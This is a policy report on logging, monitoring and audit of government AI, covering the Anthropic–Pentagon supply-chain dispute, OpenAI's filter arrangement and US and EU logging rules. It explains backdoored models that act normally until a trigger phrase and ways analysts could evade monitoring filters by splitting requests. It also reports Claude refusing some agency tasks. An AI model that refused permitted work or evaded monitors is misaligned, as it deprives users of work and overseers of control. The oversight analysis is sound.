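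Suppose the integrator keeps traces for a year but the cloud host deletes its request logs after 30 days. If the agency discovers an overpayment six months later, it can find out what the integrator's software sent, but not which model the cloud host used to answer. Notice of a change can also fail to reach the agency. The developer might give the cloud host 60 days' notice that it will retire a model, and the cloud host might tell the integrator 30 days before the retirement date. If the integrator has no duty to tell the agency, the agency will learn of the change only through its own tests, if at all. To prevent these gaps, the agency can require the integrator to put the same record-keeping and notice duties into its contracts with suppliers, and require those suppliers to do likewise.

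Vendors also have to learn of a problem before they can fix it. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the general commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with partner companies and the government on a solution once it learned of the refusals. When a developer can't see prompts, it depends on someone else to report such problems.

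None of these arrangements cover work that staff do through personal accounts. If an officer pastes a claimant's letter into a chatbot on a private account, the vendor has the letter, but the agency has no trace of the exchange, no contract covering it and no say in how long the vendor keeps the letter. The agency's case system records only the officer's decision. Counting requests at a gateway also misses the exchange, because it never went through the gateway.

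An agency can block chatbot sites on its own network. The Department of Homeland Security ordered such firewall blocks when the government stopped using Anthropic's tools in 2026. But a block does not stop an officer from photographing the letter with a private phone and giving it to a chatbot there. Giving staff an approved tool that does the job well probably reduces the temptation more than a block does, and the tool leaves records.

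### Misuse monitoring and eyes-off handling

Developers read customers' traffic to catch misuse and diagnose faults. The commercial version of Claude has real-time safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. When three faults degraded Claude in 2025, Anthropic's engineers took longer to fix them because of the company's limits on reading users' conversations.

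Agencies have good reasons to object to vendors reading their data. A benefit claim may contain a medical diagnosis or the address of someone hiding from a violent partner, and the claimant never agreed to let a software company read it. Agencies therefore ask for eyes-off handling, under which vendor staff may read government prompts and outputs only in defined, logged cases. They also want vendors to delete the data quickly. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other federal agencies, has drafted its own contract wording on data handling.

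The exceptions matter a great deal because most flags are false when misuse is rare. Suppose one in 100,000 requests to the claims assistant is real misuse, such as an officer looking up a former partner. At 10,000 requests a day, that is one case every ten days. If the vendor's filter wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent requests, it produces about 100 false flags in that time. Vendor staff who opened every flagged request would read claimants' files from about 100 innocent requests for each real case.

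A vendor can delete its logs quickly with little harm if the agency keeps its own copy for as long as it needs one. An agency that relies on the vendor's logs and also insists on quick deletion will cause its own evidence to be deleted.

In Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security users, a monitoring safeguard records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the safeguard can't block a request or change the model's behaviour. This unusual compromise would keep claimants' files from the vendor, but the scores are useful only if somebody on the government's side reads them.

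The benefits agency could go a little further by running the developer's filter itself, reviewing the flagged claims and sending the developer monthly counts with a few redacted examples. That would help the developer find faults, and the agency would catch most misuse by individual officers. The arrangement would not work if the agency's leaders were responsible for the misuse, because the agency would be reporting on itself. A similar problem led to the falling-out between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

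### What Anthropic could see and control at the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, has used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partner platforms since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, while negotiating a new deployment with Anthropic, the Department demanded that the company permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

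On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and he made the designation formal on 3 March under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation in a California district court and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

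In an early argument, the Department told the California court in March that Anthropic could remotely disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour before or during a military operation if the company felt that its red lines were being crossed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Department's chief negotiator, described Claude in a four-page memorandum as "a black box controlled by a hostile party" and warned that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

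Anthropic replied in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit in April, that it had no such control. It said that once the Department deploys a model in a secure environment, Anthropic can't access, alter or shut it down, and has no "back door or remote kill switch". Nor can it see how the Department uses the model or run any runtime monitoring there. A deployed model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Department test before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic's cleared engineers can work on a deployed model only if the Department lets them in, under its supervision.

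If this account is right, Anthropic could forbid mass surveillance in a contract but could not find out whether the Department was complying, so it could not enforce its own usage policy. The account comes largely from Anthropic's own head of public sector, who has an interest in the dispute, but the California court called the evidence on access to deployed models unrebutted. In the appeal, however, Michael submitted a declaration listing ways Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery, and Anthropic disputed it.

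The government's argument changed within weeks. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the Department's use of Claude. His 24 March declaration dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. By summer, the government was telling the California court that real-time access was not its "true concern" and that the danger was a "poisoned" new version.

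On an isolated network, a poisoned update is technically more plausible than a remote shutdown. A developer could in principle train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular phrase, and black-box tests can't rule that out because testers can't try every input. The Department's testing reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, and the same is true for every developer whose model the Department can't inspect. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the only difference was its distrust of the company.

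One episode shows how unreliably information can pass through a chain of suppliers. An Anthropic executive made a comment to a company that supplied operational software to the Department, which took the comment as questioning the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael cited the comment as evidence of hostility. The record before the California court didn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the legality of its use or something else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection to the use.

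Anthropic and the Department also disagreed about whether the company wanted a role in military decisions. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the Department to call them in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. Anthropic denied seeking any approval role and offered contract language stating that it had no veto. The arrangement Michael described would have given the company some visibility into classified use, but only when the Department chose to call.

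### Two courts, two statutes

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found it undisputed that the company had no backdoor access to its models once they were in a national security system. The statute at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not a company's open position on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

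Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government's side in the appeal, thinks Lin paid too little attention to what the military needs from a supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he points to the operational uncertainty created when the vendor of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. This objection applies even if the vendor has no kill switch and never touches the model again, because a commander may still be unable to predict whether the model will refuse an order.

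The D.C. Circuit had asked the parties whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The law firm Jones Walker expected the technical case for the designation to fail if the judges accepted the same facts as Lin. But Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the question of a kill switch, because the Department would still worry about an unpredictable model. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of trust and possible new red lines.

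In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Katsas based the decision largely on the control that Anthropic exercises before delivery. The company trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims, finding that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

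The statute in this case is broader than the one in California. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to deny or disrupt its use. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow. Neither definition required bad intentions, so the majority considered Anthropic's actions, not its motives.

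Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point. She concluded from the same statute and its history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She argued that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Department considers unreasonable necessarily counts as a manipulator. CCIA shares her worry that a supplier could now be treated as a security risk because of ordinary licence terms.

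Because the statutes differ, the courts could agree about what Anthropic can access after deployment but disagree about whether it is a supply-chain risk. Their findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. In summarizing its reasons, the D.C. Circuit relied on built-in refusals and uncertainty about performance, not on an ability to access a running model. The evidence that Anthropic can control a deployed model remotely is therefore weak in both cases. There is strong evidence that a developer shapes what its model will do, but this applies to every developer.

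Agencies can measure refusals fairly easily. The CDC's users could see at once that Claude had refused their requests. An agency can test a model on the tasks it expects to need before accepting it, count the refusals, and repeat the test after every update. It can also write a maximum refusal rate into the contract. Anthropic named acceptance criteria and operational controls among the less drastic measures the Department could have taken.

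On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The decision of 25 September stands until the full court acts.

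### What OpenAI can verify

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department on the day the government broke with Anthropic, and chose an arrangement that lets the vendor see much more. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment that runs only in the cloud, with safety filters that OpenAI operates and updates. OpenAI does not supply models for field devices. Cleared OpenAI engineers work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". The company contends that this setup lets it "independently verify" that the Department doesn't cross three red lines, on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

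The contract allows use for all lawful purposes, the term Anthropic had refused. It adds limits that refer to existing laws and policies, and OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. An addition announced on 2 March prohibits intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

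Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information obtained and the California court later described. His opinion alone counts for little, because he runs a competitor that had just lost its government business, but there are technical reasons to doubt that filters can verify this much. A filter checks prompts and outputs, but whether a use crosses a red line also depends on facts outside them.

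| Red line | What a filter could notice | What it could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Mass domestic surveillance | Thousands of requests about named people | Whether they are Americans, who collected the data and whether the tracking is intentional |
| Autonomous weapons | Images of targets, or questions about striking them | Whether a person approved the strike |
| High-stakes automated decisions | Requests to score or rank people | Whether an official reviewed the result |

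An analyst's request for the model to summarise 5,000 phone records looks the same whether a court approved the collection or nobody did. An analyst can also split a job into small requests that each look harmless, or do the sensitive part with another company's model. OpenAI's cleared staff could ask about context, which is an advantage over software alone. But OpenAI doesn't specify in its announcement which records they may read, how long it keeps them or what happens if the Department declines to answer.

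OpenAI is also too confident that a cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons. It reasons that such weapons need a model on the device. But a drone with a reliable radio link could send images to a cloud model and act on the reply, although delay and jamming would make that a poor design.

OpenAI can therefore detect some violations but can't verify that there are none. Anthropic could do less with Claude Gov, where it saw neither the prompts nor the risk scores.

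The arrangement that gave the vendor more visibility also gave it more control. A vendor that runs and updates filters on a live service has more technical means to interrupt a military operation than one that delivered a model to a closed network. If remote interference had been the Department's main worry, OpenAI's arrangement should have troubled it more than Anthropic's. The Department may reasonably have given more weight to OpenAI's agreement to allow use for all lawful purposes, since a supplier that claims no right to refuse has less reason to interfere. OpenAI itself told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

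### Outside observers with inside access

An agency that can't inspect a developer's internal work could rely on a third party that can. In October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

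Access to a vendor's unpublished evidence can change an assessment. METR's October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's risk report found that examples withheld from the public version made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested, so a customer who saw only the public version would have judged the monitoring too favourably.

These assessors have less authority and independence than bank examiners, however. Bank examiners work for a public regulator with legal powers, whereas the companies invited these assessors and agreed to the scope of their work. An assessor that depends on a company's goodwill for continued access may hesitate to publish something damaging, even if the company has no veto.

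Embedded assessors could be most useful to agencies for answering narrow factual questions about the developer. The benefits agency might want to know whether the developer has changed the model without changing its name, or whether the developer's staff opened government prompts outside the permitted cases. An assessor with access to deployment records and staff access logs could answer both questions without showing the agency any weights or other customers' data. The assessor could also confirm the hash of the model the developer delivered, which the agency could compare with the hash of the copy on an isolated network.

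This would require changing the current arrangements, which exist to assess the companies' models and safeguards, not to answer customers' questions. An agency would need a contractual right to question the assessor and get answers by a deadline. It should also know when the developer has redacted part of an answer, since a report with an unmarked gap could be more misleading than no report.

Assessors at a developer would still be unable to see the integrator's instructions, the agency's database or the officers' decisions, so they could not have found the renamed income field. Assessors at Anthropic could not have determined whether the Pentagon was using Claude for mass surveillance, because the company had no records of the Pentagon's use of the model. An observer on the government's side would need clearance and access to the Department's logs, which only the government can grant.

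## What do governments require to be logged, monitored and opened to audit?

The US and the EU both require public bodies to monitor AI that helps decide matters such as benefit claims, but neither lists the facts that a claims assistant's log must contain. US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they monitor such systems. The corresponding EU requirements start on 2 December 2027, and some systems will have until August 2030.

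### High-impact AI in US agencies

The main US rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers high-impact AI, which is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI used this way to decide requests for critical federal benefits is high-impact. If the hypothetical benefits agency were a US federal body, its claims assistant would almost certainly qualify.

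Having an officer sign every decision would not change that, because the category applies with or without human oversight. The agency could argue that officers rely mainly on their own reading of the file, so the assistant is not a principal basis for the decision. It would have to submit this argument in writing to its chief AI officer and publish a summary. The agency's own traces might be evidence against the argument, since the officer who handled the 3 March claim accepted the recommendation after nine seconds.

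For high-impact AI, agencies must conduct testing and periodic human review "where feasible" to identify harm to the system's performance and security, including possible violations of privacy and civil rights law. They must design the monitoring to detect changes after launch to the system, its context of use and its data, such as the renamed income field. But OMB sets no frequency, sample size or tolerable error rate, and it requires traceability only "where possible". An agency that rechecks only 50 claims a month could therefore say that it complies.

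If a high-impact system does not meet the minimum practices, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". However, the chief AI officer can waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary. Pilots are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and they are limited in scale and duration, but OMB doesn't define either limit.

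OMB can ask an agency for evidence that it follows the practices, but M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not use it to enforce the practices or obtain the trace of a decision.

### Contract terms for monitoring

Agencies need vendors' cooperation to evaluate many of these systems, so OMB issued a second memorandum, on contracts, the same day. The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), or M-25-22, applies to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency uses an option to extend them after that date. The contract must let the agency evaluate performance and risks regularly, for example every three or six months. The vendor must provide the access and time this takes, and the contract can't stop the agency from sharing the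 vendor's test methods and results internally.

The test data should resemble live data and "should not be accessible to the vendor". An agency can't fully comply when the vendor hosts the model, but it can still withhold the correct answers. M-25-22 also lets vendors run the tests themselves "when most appropriate". The agency must then monitor the testing closely and get results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

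The contract terms that would protect an agency against an unannounced model change are optional. OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor restore the previous version if the new one falls short. Agencies "should consider" requiring notice of new AI features and components. Without such a term, an agency has no right under this memorandum to advance notice when a vendor replaces a model.

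Agencies must also have processes to ensure that vendors keep government data only when the contract reasonably requires it. This protects claimants' privacy, but it gives the agency another reason to store its own copy of prompts and replies.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, adds requirements for buying language models. It implements an executive order against ideological bias in government AI, so monitoring is not its main subject. When agencies invite bids, they must request four things from the vendor:

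- an acceptable use policy
- a "card" that summarises the model, the system or its data, including known risks and test scores
- tutorials, developer guides or similar help for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the order's principles, such as an inbox

The first three describe a product in general, not how it handled a particular claim. The inbox collects evidence during use, but only when a user notices a problem.

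Agencies may also ask for optional items that would help with monitoring, including the standing instructions given to the model, the types of output that filters restrict, and any controls added by a reseller or integrator. An agency that collects these at purchase can compare them with later versions if its contract requires the vendor to supply updates. OMB advises agencies to avoid requiring sensitive technical data such as model weights where practicable, so most will still depend on black-box tests.

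Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The second criticism seems fair, because agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". They should amend a contract before using an option to extend it, but a contract with years left to run could stay unchanged for most of the time the memorandum is in force. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) made M-26-04 mandatory department-wide policy, with internal controls and documentation standards for the use of AI as well as its purchase.

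### Security logs and how long agencies keep them

Federal agencies also keep logs to detect intruders and investigate break-ins. Memorandum M-21-31 set the rules for these logs from 2021 until OMB rescinded it on 22 May 2026. OMB had concluded that some of the memorandum's requirements, such as keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility", were neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Its replacement, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (OMB M-26-14, 2026), covers systems that agencies operate and systems that others operate for them, so it would cover the integrator's claims service.

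The logs must show which account performed an operation, which network addresses were involved, which data someone accessed, changed or destroyed, and which actions changed access privileges. They also need accurate timestamps from synchronised clocks, which would help the benefits agency put the steps of a claim in order. But M-26-14 does not require logging of prompts, outputs or model versions. It mentions AI mainly as a tool for attackers and for the analysts who study the logs.

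Agencies must keep these logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. But a table of maturity levels in the same memorandum requires only three months of searchable logs at Level 3, the highest level with a deadline. The six-month requirement appears at Level 4, which has no deadline, so an agency could meet every deadline and still fall short of the stated minimum.

The deadlines run from the day CISA published its technical guide, the Logging Reference Architecture. That was 20 August 2026, according to Barmettler (2026) in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*. Agencies' logging plans were therefore due on 18 November, Level 1 is due on 18 December and Level 3 on 6 July 2027. Level 1 requires searchable and retrievable logs for only half of the hardware and software in a system's inventory. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance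 works beyond government* describes a self-assessment in the guide that checks whether an agency's logs are usable in practice, which is a better test than counting the systems that produce them.

If an agency knows or suspects that someone has broken into its network, it must give CISA and the FBI relevant logs on request, as far as the law allows. Neither body gets a general right to inspect how an AI system treats claimants.

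### National security exemptions

All four US memoranda exclude national security systems, a legal category that includes classified networks, weapons systems and systems for intelligence or military command. The exclusion applies to systems, not whole departments, so M-25-21 still covers the Pentagon's use of AI for ordinary administration. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the monitoring practices for high-impact AI on any of their systems, though OMB encourages them to. OMB also encourages agencies to apply M-26-04 to national security systems where practicable.

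The duty to stop non-compliant AI therefore does not apply to the classified uses at issue between Anthropic and the Pentagon. OMB refers agencies to the Pentagon's own policies, including its directive on autonomous weapons. The EU's AI Act also does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Logging and monitoring under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits are high-risk. The Act gives different duties to the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. At the benefits agency, the integrator would normally be the provider and the agency the deployer. But if the agency commissioned the assistant and launched it under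 the agency's name, the agency could be both and would then have both sets of duties.

The European Union's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It defines the events by what they are for:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
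- helping the deployer monitor its operation

The provider has to work out which data serve these purposes. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

Only remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd, has a list of minimum log fields. The logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. A police force would therefore have to record which officer checked a face match, but a benefits agency has no equally explicit duty to record which officer accepted a system's recommendation. This difference is hard to justify, because the officer's identity matters just as much to someone who loses their housing support.

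Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs "under their control". If only the cloud host controls the record of which model answered, the host could delete that record early without the integrator or the agency breaching the retention rule.

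Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use, so vague instructions can weaken the agency's monitoring duty. If the agency has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. It must also report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider.

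The European Union's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* (2024) requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime so that they can keep checking its compliance. Deployers may supply some of this data, such as the benefits agency's findings of overpayments, but the article does not give the integrator a right to the agency's case files.

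### The new EU dates

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. Articles 12, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to benefits systems and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union attributed the delay to late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities.

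The amendments did not postpone Article 72, so it has formally applied since August 2026. It has little practical effect yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to 2027 or 2028. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template. If it publishes on that date, providers of Annex III systems will have three months to use the template before the main duties begin.

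Systems that enter service before 2 December 2027 get more time to comply. If the claims assistant is one of them, the integrator and the agency have until 2 August 2030. A significant design change after the 2027 date ends this grace period early. A new model version might count as such a change, so a vendor that wants to avoid the logging duty has some reason to call its updates minor.

The Digital Omnibus also strengthened access along the supply chain. The provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs for compliance. Breaking this duty can now lead to a fine. The benefits agency is not a party to the agreement, but its integrator could use the agreement to get model version records and notice of changes from the developer.

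National authorities supervise most systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises the provider when the same company developed both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and the courts. The Office can inspect premises, order access to a system and require a company to keep relevant data. If the model's developer had also built the claims assistant, the AI Office would supervise that developer, while a national authority would still supervise the agency as deployer.

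### The logging standard and model clauses

The international standard ISO/IEC 24970, on logging for AI systems, could supply some of the detail missing from Article 12. It was still a draft in 2025. Even once it is finished, companies that follow it would be presumed to comply with the Act only if European standards bodies adopted it and the Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

An agency that adopts the EU's model clauses for buying AI now could get by contract much of what the Act will not require until 2027 or later. A group of public procurement specialists supported by the Commission updated the clauses in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses are voluntary and include terms on automatic logging and audits, but the agency still has to list the fields it needs.

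### Canada, the UK and Australia

Canada gives its government the clearest access right. The federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to monitor the outcomes of automated decision systems on a schedule. When a department uses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to access and test it for a particular audit, investigation or court case, and to authorise outsiders to review it. An integrator that rents a language model can grant this right over its own code but not over the model's weights. To test the model directly, a department also needs the developer's agreement. The directive does not cover national security systems.

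The UK has no comparable general duty to monitor government AI in use. Central government bodies must publish records describing certain algorithmic tools, but these records don't include logs of the tools' decisions. Data protection law requires police and other law-enforcement bodies to log when staff collect, alter, consult, disclose, combine or erase personal data in automated systems. The Information Commissioner can ask for these logs, which can show who opened a file but not why a model recommended an arrest.

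Australia's policy on responsible government use of AI requires agencies to name people accountable for their AI use and to keep reviewing uses they rate as high-risk. The policy excludes the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community, and it doesn't specify which fields agencies must record for each decision.

| Rule | Who must record or monitor | What | For how long | Who may inspect | What follows a breach |
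|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, M-25-21 | Agency | Performance, security and adverse impacts of high-impact AI | Not set | OMB can request evidence of compliance | Agency must stop using the AI function unless it has a waiver |
| US, M-25-22 | Agency, with access from the vendor | Regular evaluations, using data the agency has defined | Set by contract | Agency | Remedies in the contract |
| US, M-26-04 | Vendor of a language model | Use policy, card, user help and feedback channel | Not set | Agency | Possible termination if the vendor refuses to correct a problem |
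| US, M-26-14 | Agency, including for systems that others run for it | Accounts, network addresses, data access and privilege changes | 6 months searchable, 12 months retrievable | Agency's security centre, and CISA and the FBI after a suspected break-in | No penalty set |
| EU, Articles 12, 19 and 72 | Provider | Events relevant to risk, modification and monitoring, plus performance data | At least 6 months for logs under its control | Market surveillance authority or AI Office | For logging failures, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
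| EU, Article 26 | Deployer | Operation of the system, incidents and automatic logs | At least 6 months for logs under its control | Market surveillance authority | Possible fines, though each country decides how far they apply to public bodies |
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Department | Decisions and their outcomes | Set by general records rules | The government and outsiders it authorises | Internal compliance measures |

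The fines in the table apply in full to large companies. For smaller ones, the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts.

### Which parts of a claim's trace the rules cover

If the US rules applied to the housing claim of 3 March, the security logs kept under M-26-14 should identify the account that used the system, the time of the lookup and the income record that the assistant tried to open. The logs would not have to show that the lookup returned nothing, so they might not reveal the cause of the overpayment.

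M-25-21 would require the agency to watch for changes in the assistant and its data. Either a daily count of empty income lookups or periodic human review of a few claims appears to satisfy this requirement, but the count would catch the fault quickly, while the review might miss it for months.

Under the EU rules, the integrator would have to decide which events Article 12 covers. The case for recording the model version is strong, because the logs must help identify substantial modifications and a new model may be one. Almost any monitoring requires the time of each request. Whether the empty lookup must be logged is easier to dispute. The agency could argue that missing income data may put a claimant's rights at risk, while the integrator could reply that the lookup worked as designed.

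For a benefits system, neither the US nor the EU rules specify these parts of the trace:

- the name and version of the model that answered, or its temperature and output limit
- the version of the system instructions
- the version of each benefit rule that the assistant retrieved
- the value that a tool returned
- the recommendation and explanation that the officer read
- what the output filter removed
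- the officer's final decision and the time it took
- whether the decision turned out to be right

Some of these may be necessary to meet a broader duty. For example, an agency can hardly monitor accuracy without keeping recommendations and checking some outcomes, though it could do this for only a sample of claims. Government records laws may also require agencies to keep the final decision, usually in the case file rather than the trace.

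The retention periods are also a problem for this claim. The EU's six-month minimum, counted from 3 March, ends on 3 September, and the agency discovered the overpayment on 14 September. An agency that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the trace 11 days earlier. The Act requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which here would be longer than the minimum. In the US, the security logs would be retrievable until the following March, but the AI memoranda set no period for the rest of the trace.

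The benefits agency would therefore need its contract with the integrator to list the missing fields and set a retention period longer than its overpayment checks and appeals. M-25-22 supports US agencies that ask for monitoring access, and the GSA has drafted standard wording.

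## What have agencies and vendors disputed about audit and access?

Agencies and vendors have disputed how much a vendor must reveal about how a system works, who pays for the records, and who is responsible for suppliers further up the supply chain. They argued over all three in 2026, when the GSA wrote a standard contract clause for AI, numbered 552.239-7001 in its purchasing regulation, the GSAR. The GSA published a first draft on 6 March, a heavily revised draft on 17 June and the final text at the end of September.

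Other agencies order from the GSA's contracts, so the clause affects many buyers. It also lets them hold vendors to some of the terms that the OMB memoranda only tell agencies to arrange. At a listening session in July, GSA officials said they wanted a clause that protects the public's data and still lets agencies adopt AI quickly, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

The final text is a class deviation, meaning the GSA departs from its published regulation before holding the formal rulemaking. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, explains that contracting officers may use a class deviation at once and must use it from its effective date, which for this clause was 19 October. They may add it to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", meaning the vendor gets something in return. If the hypothetical benefits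 agency had signed its contract for the claims assistant in 2025, it would have to bargain for the new rights. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, could not require testing under one of its existing contracts.

### How the clause changed

The March draft was GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The final version, described in Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), is narrower in most respects but gives agencies a stronger right to suspend a model.

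| Provision | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Contracts for AI capabilities, including AI that a contractor uses to do the work | Contracts under which a language model processes government data, except common products such as word processors | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, including document tools |
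| Access to government data | Human review only if strictly necessary, with a log that the government can see | Limits on human access, with audit logging | Hosting, support and similar suppliers have access only as far as the contract requires |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Suppliers covered | Anyone who directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses the AI | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
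| Vendor's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The GSA made several of its concessions in June, in the second draft of its AI contract clause. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), that draft exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties and gave vendors written notice and a chance to fix a breach before termination. It also dropped a licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over that kind of term a week before the March draft.

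Vendors also lost on some points. In August, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) asked the GSA to extend the word-processor exception to business software with built-in AI. The final clause instead expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. This makes sense for monitoring, because an officer who asks a word processor to summarise a claimant's letter sends any medical details in it to a model, just as an officer using a chatbot would.

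### Records of each step

The March draft would have given agencies much of the trace that the OMB memoranda leave out. If a system used reasoning, document retrieval or agents, it had to summarise the steps between input and output. At a minimum, the agency would get:

- a summary of the processing actions and decision points
- the system's choice of model for a request, with the reason
- the retrieval method, with links to the sources and relevant excerpts

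For the housing claim of 3 March, the routing record would have shown whether the request went to a different model, and the excerpts would have preserved the housing rules as they stood that day. The summary might have been less useful, because "Checked household income" would accurately summarise a lookup that came back empty but leave out the cause of the overpayment.

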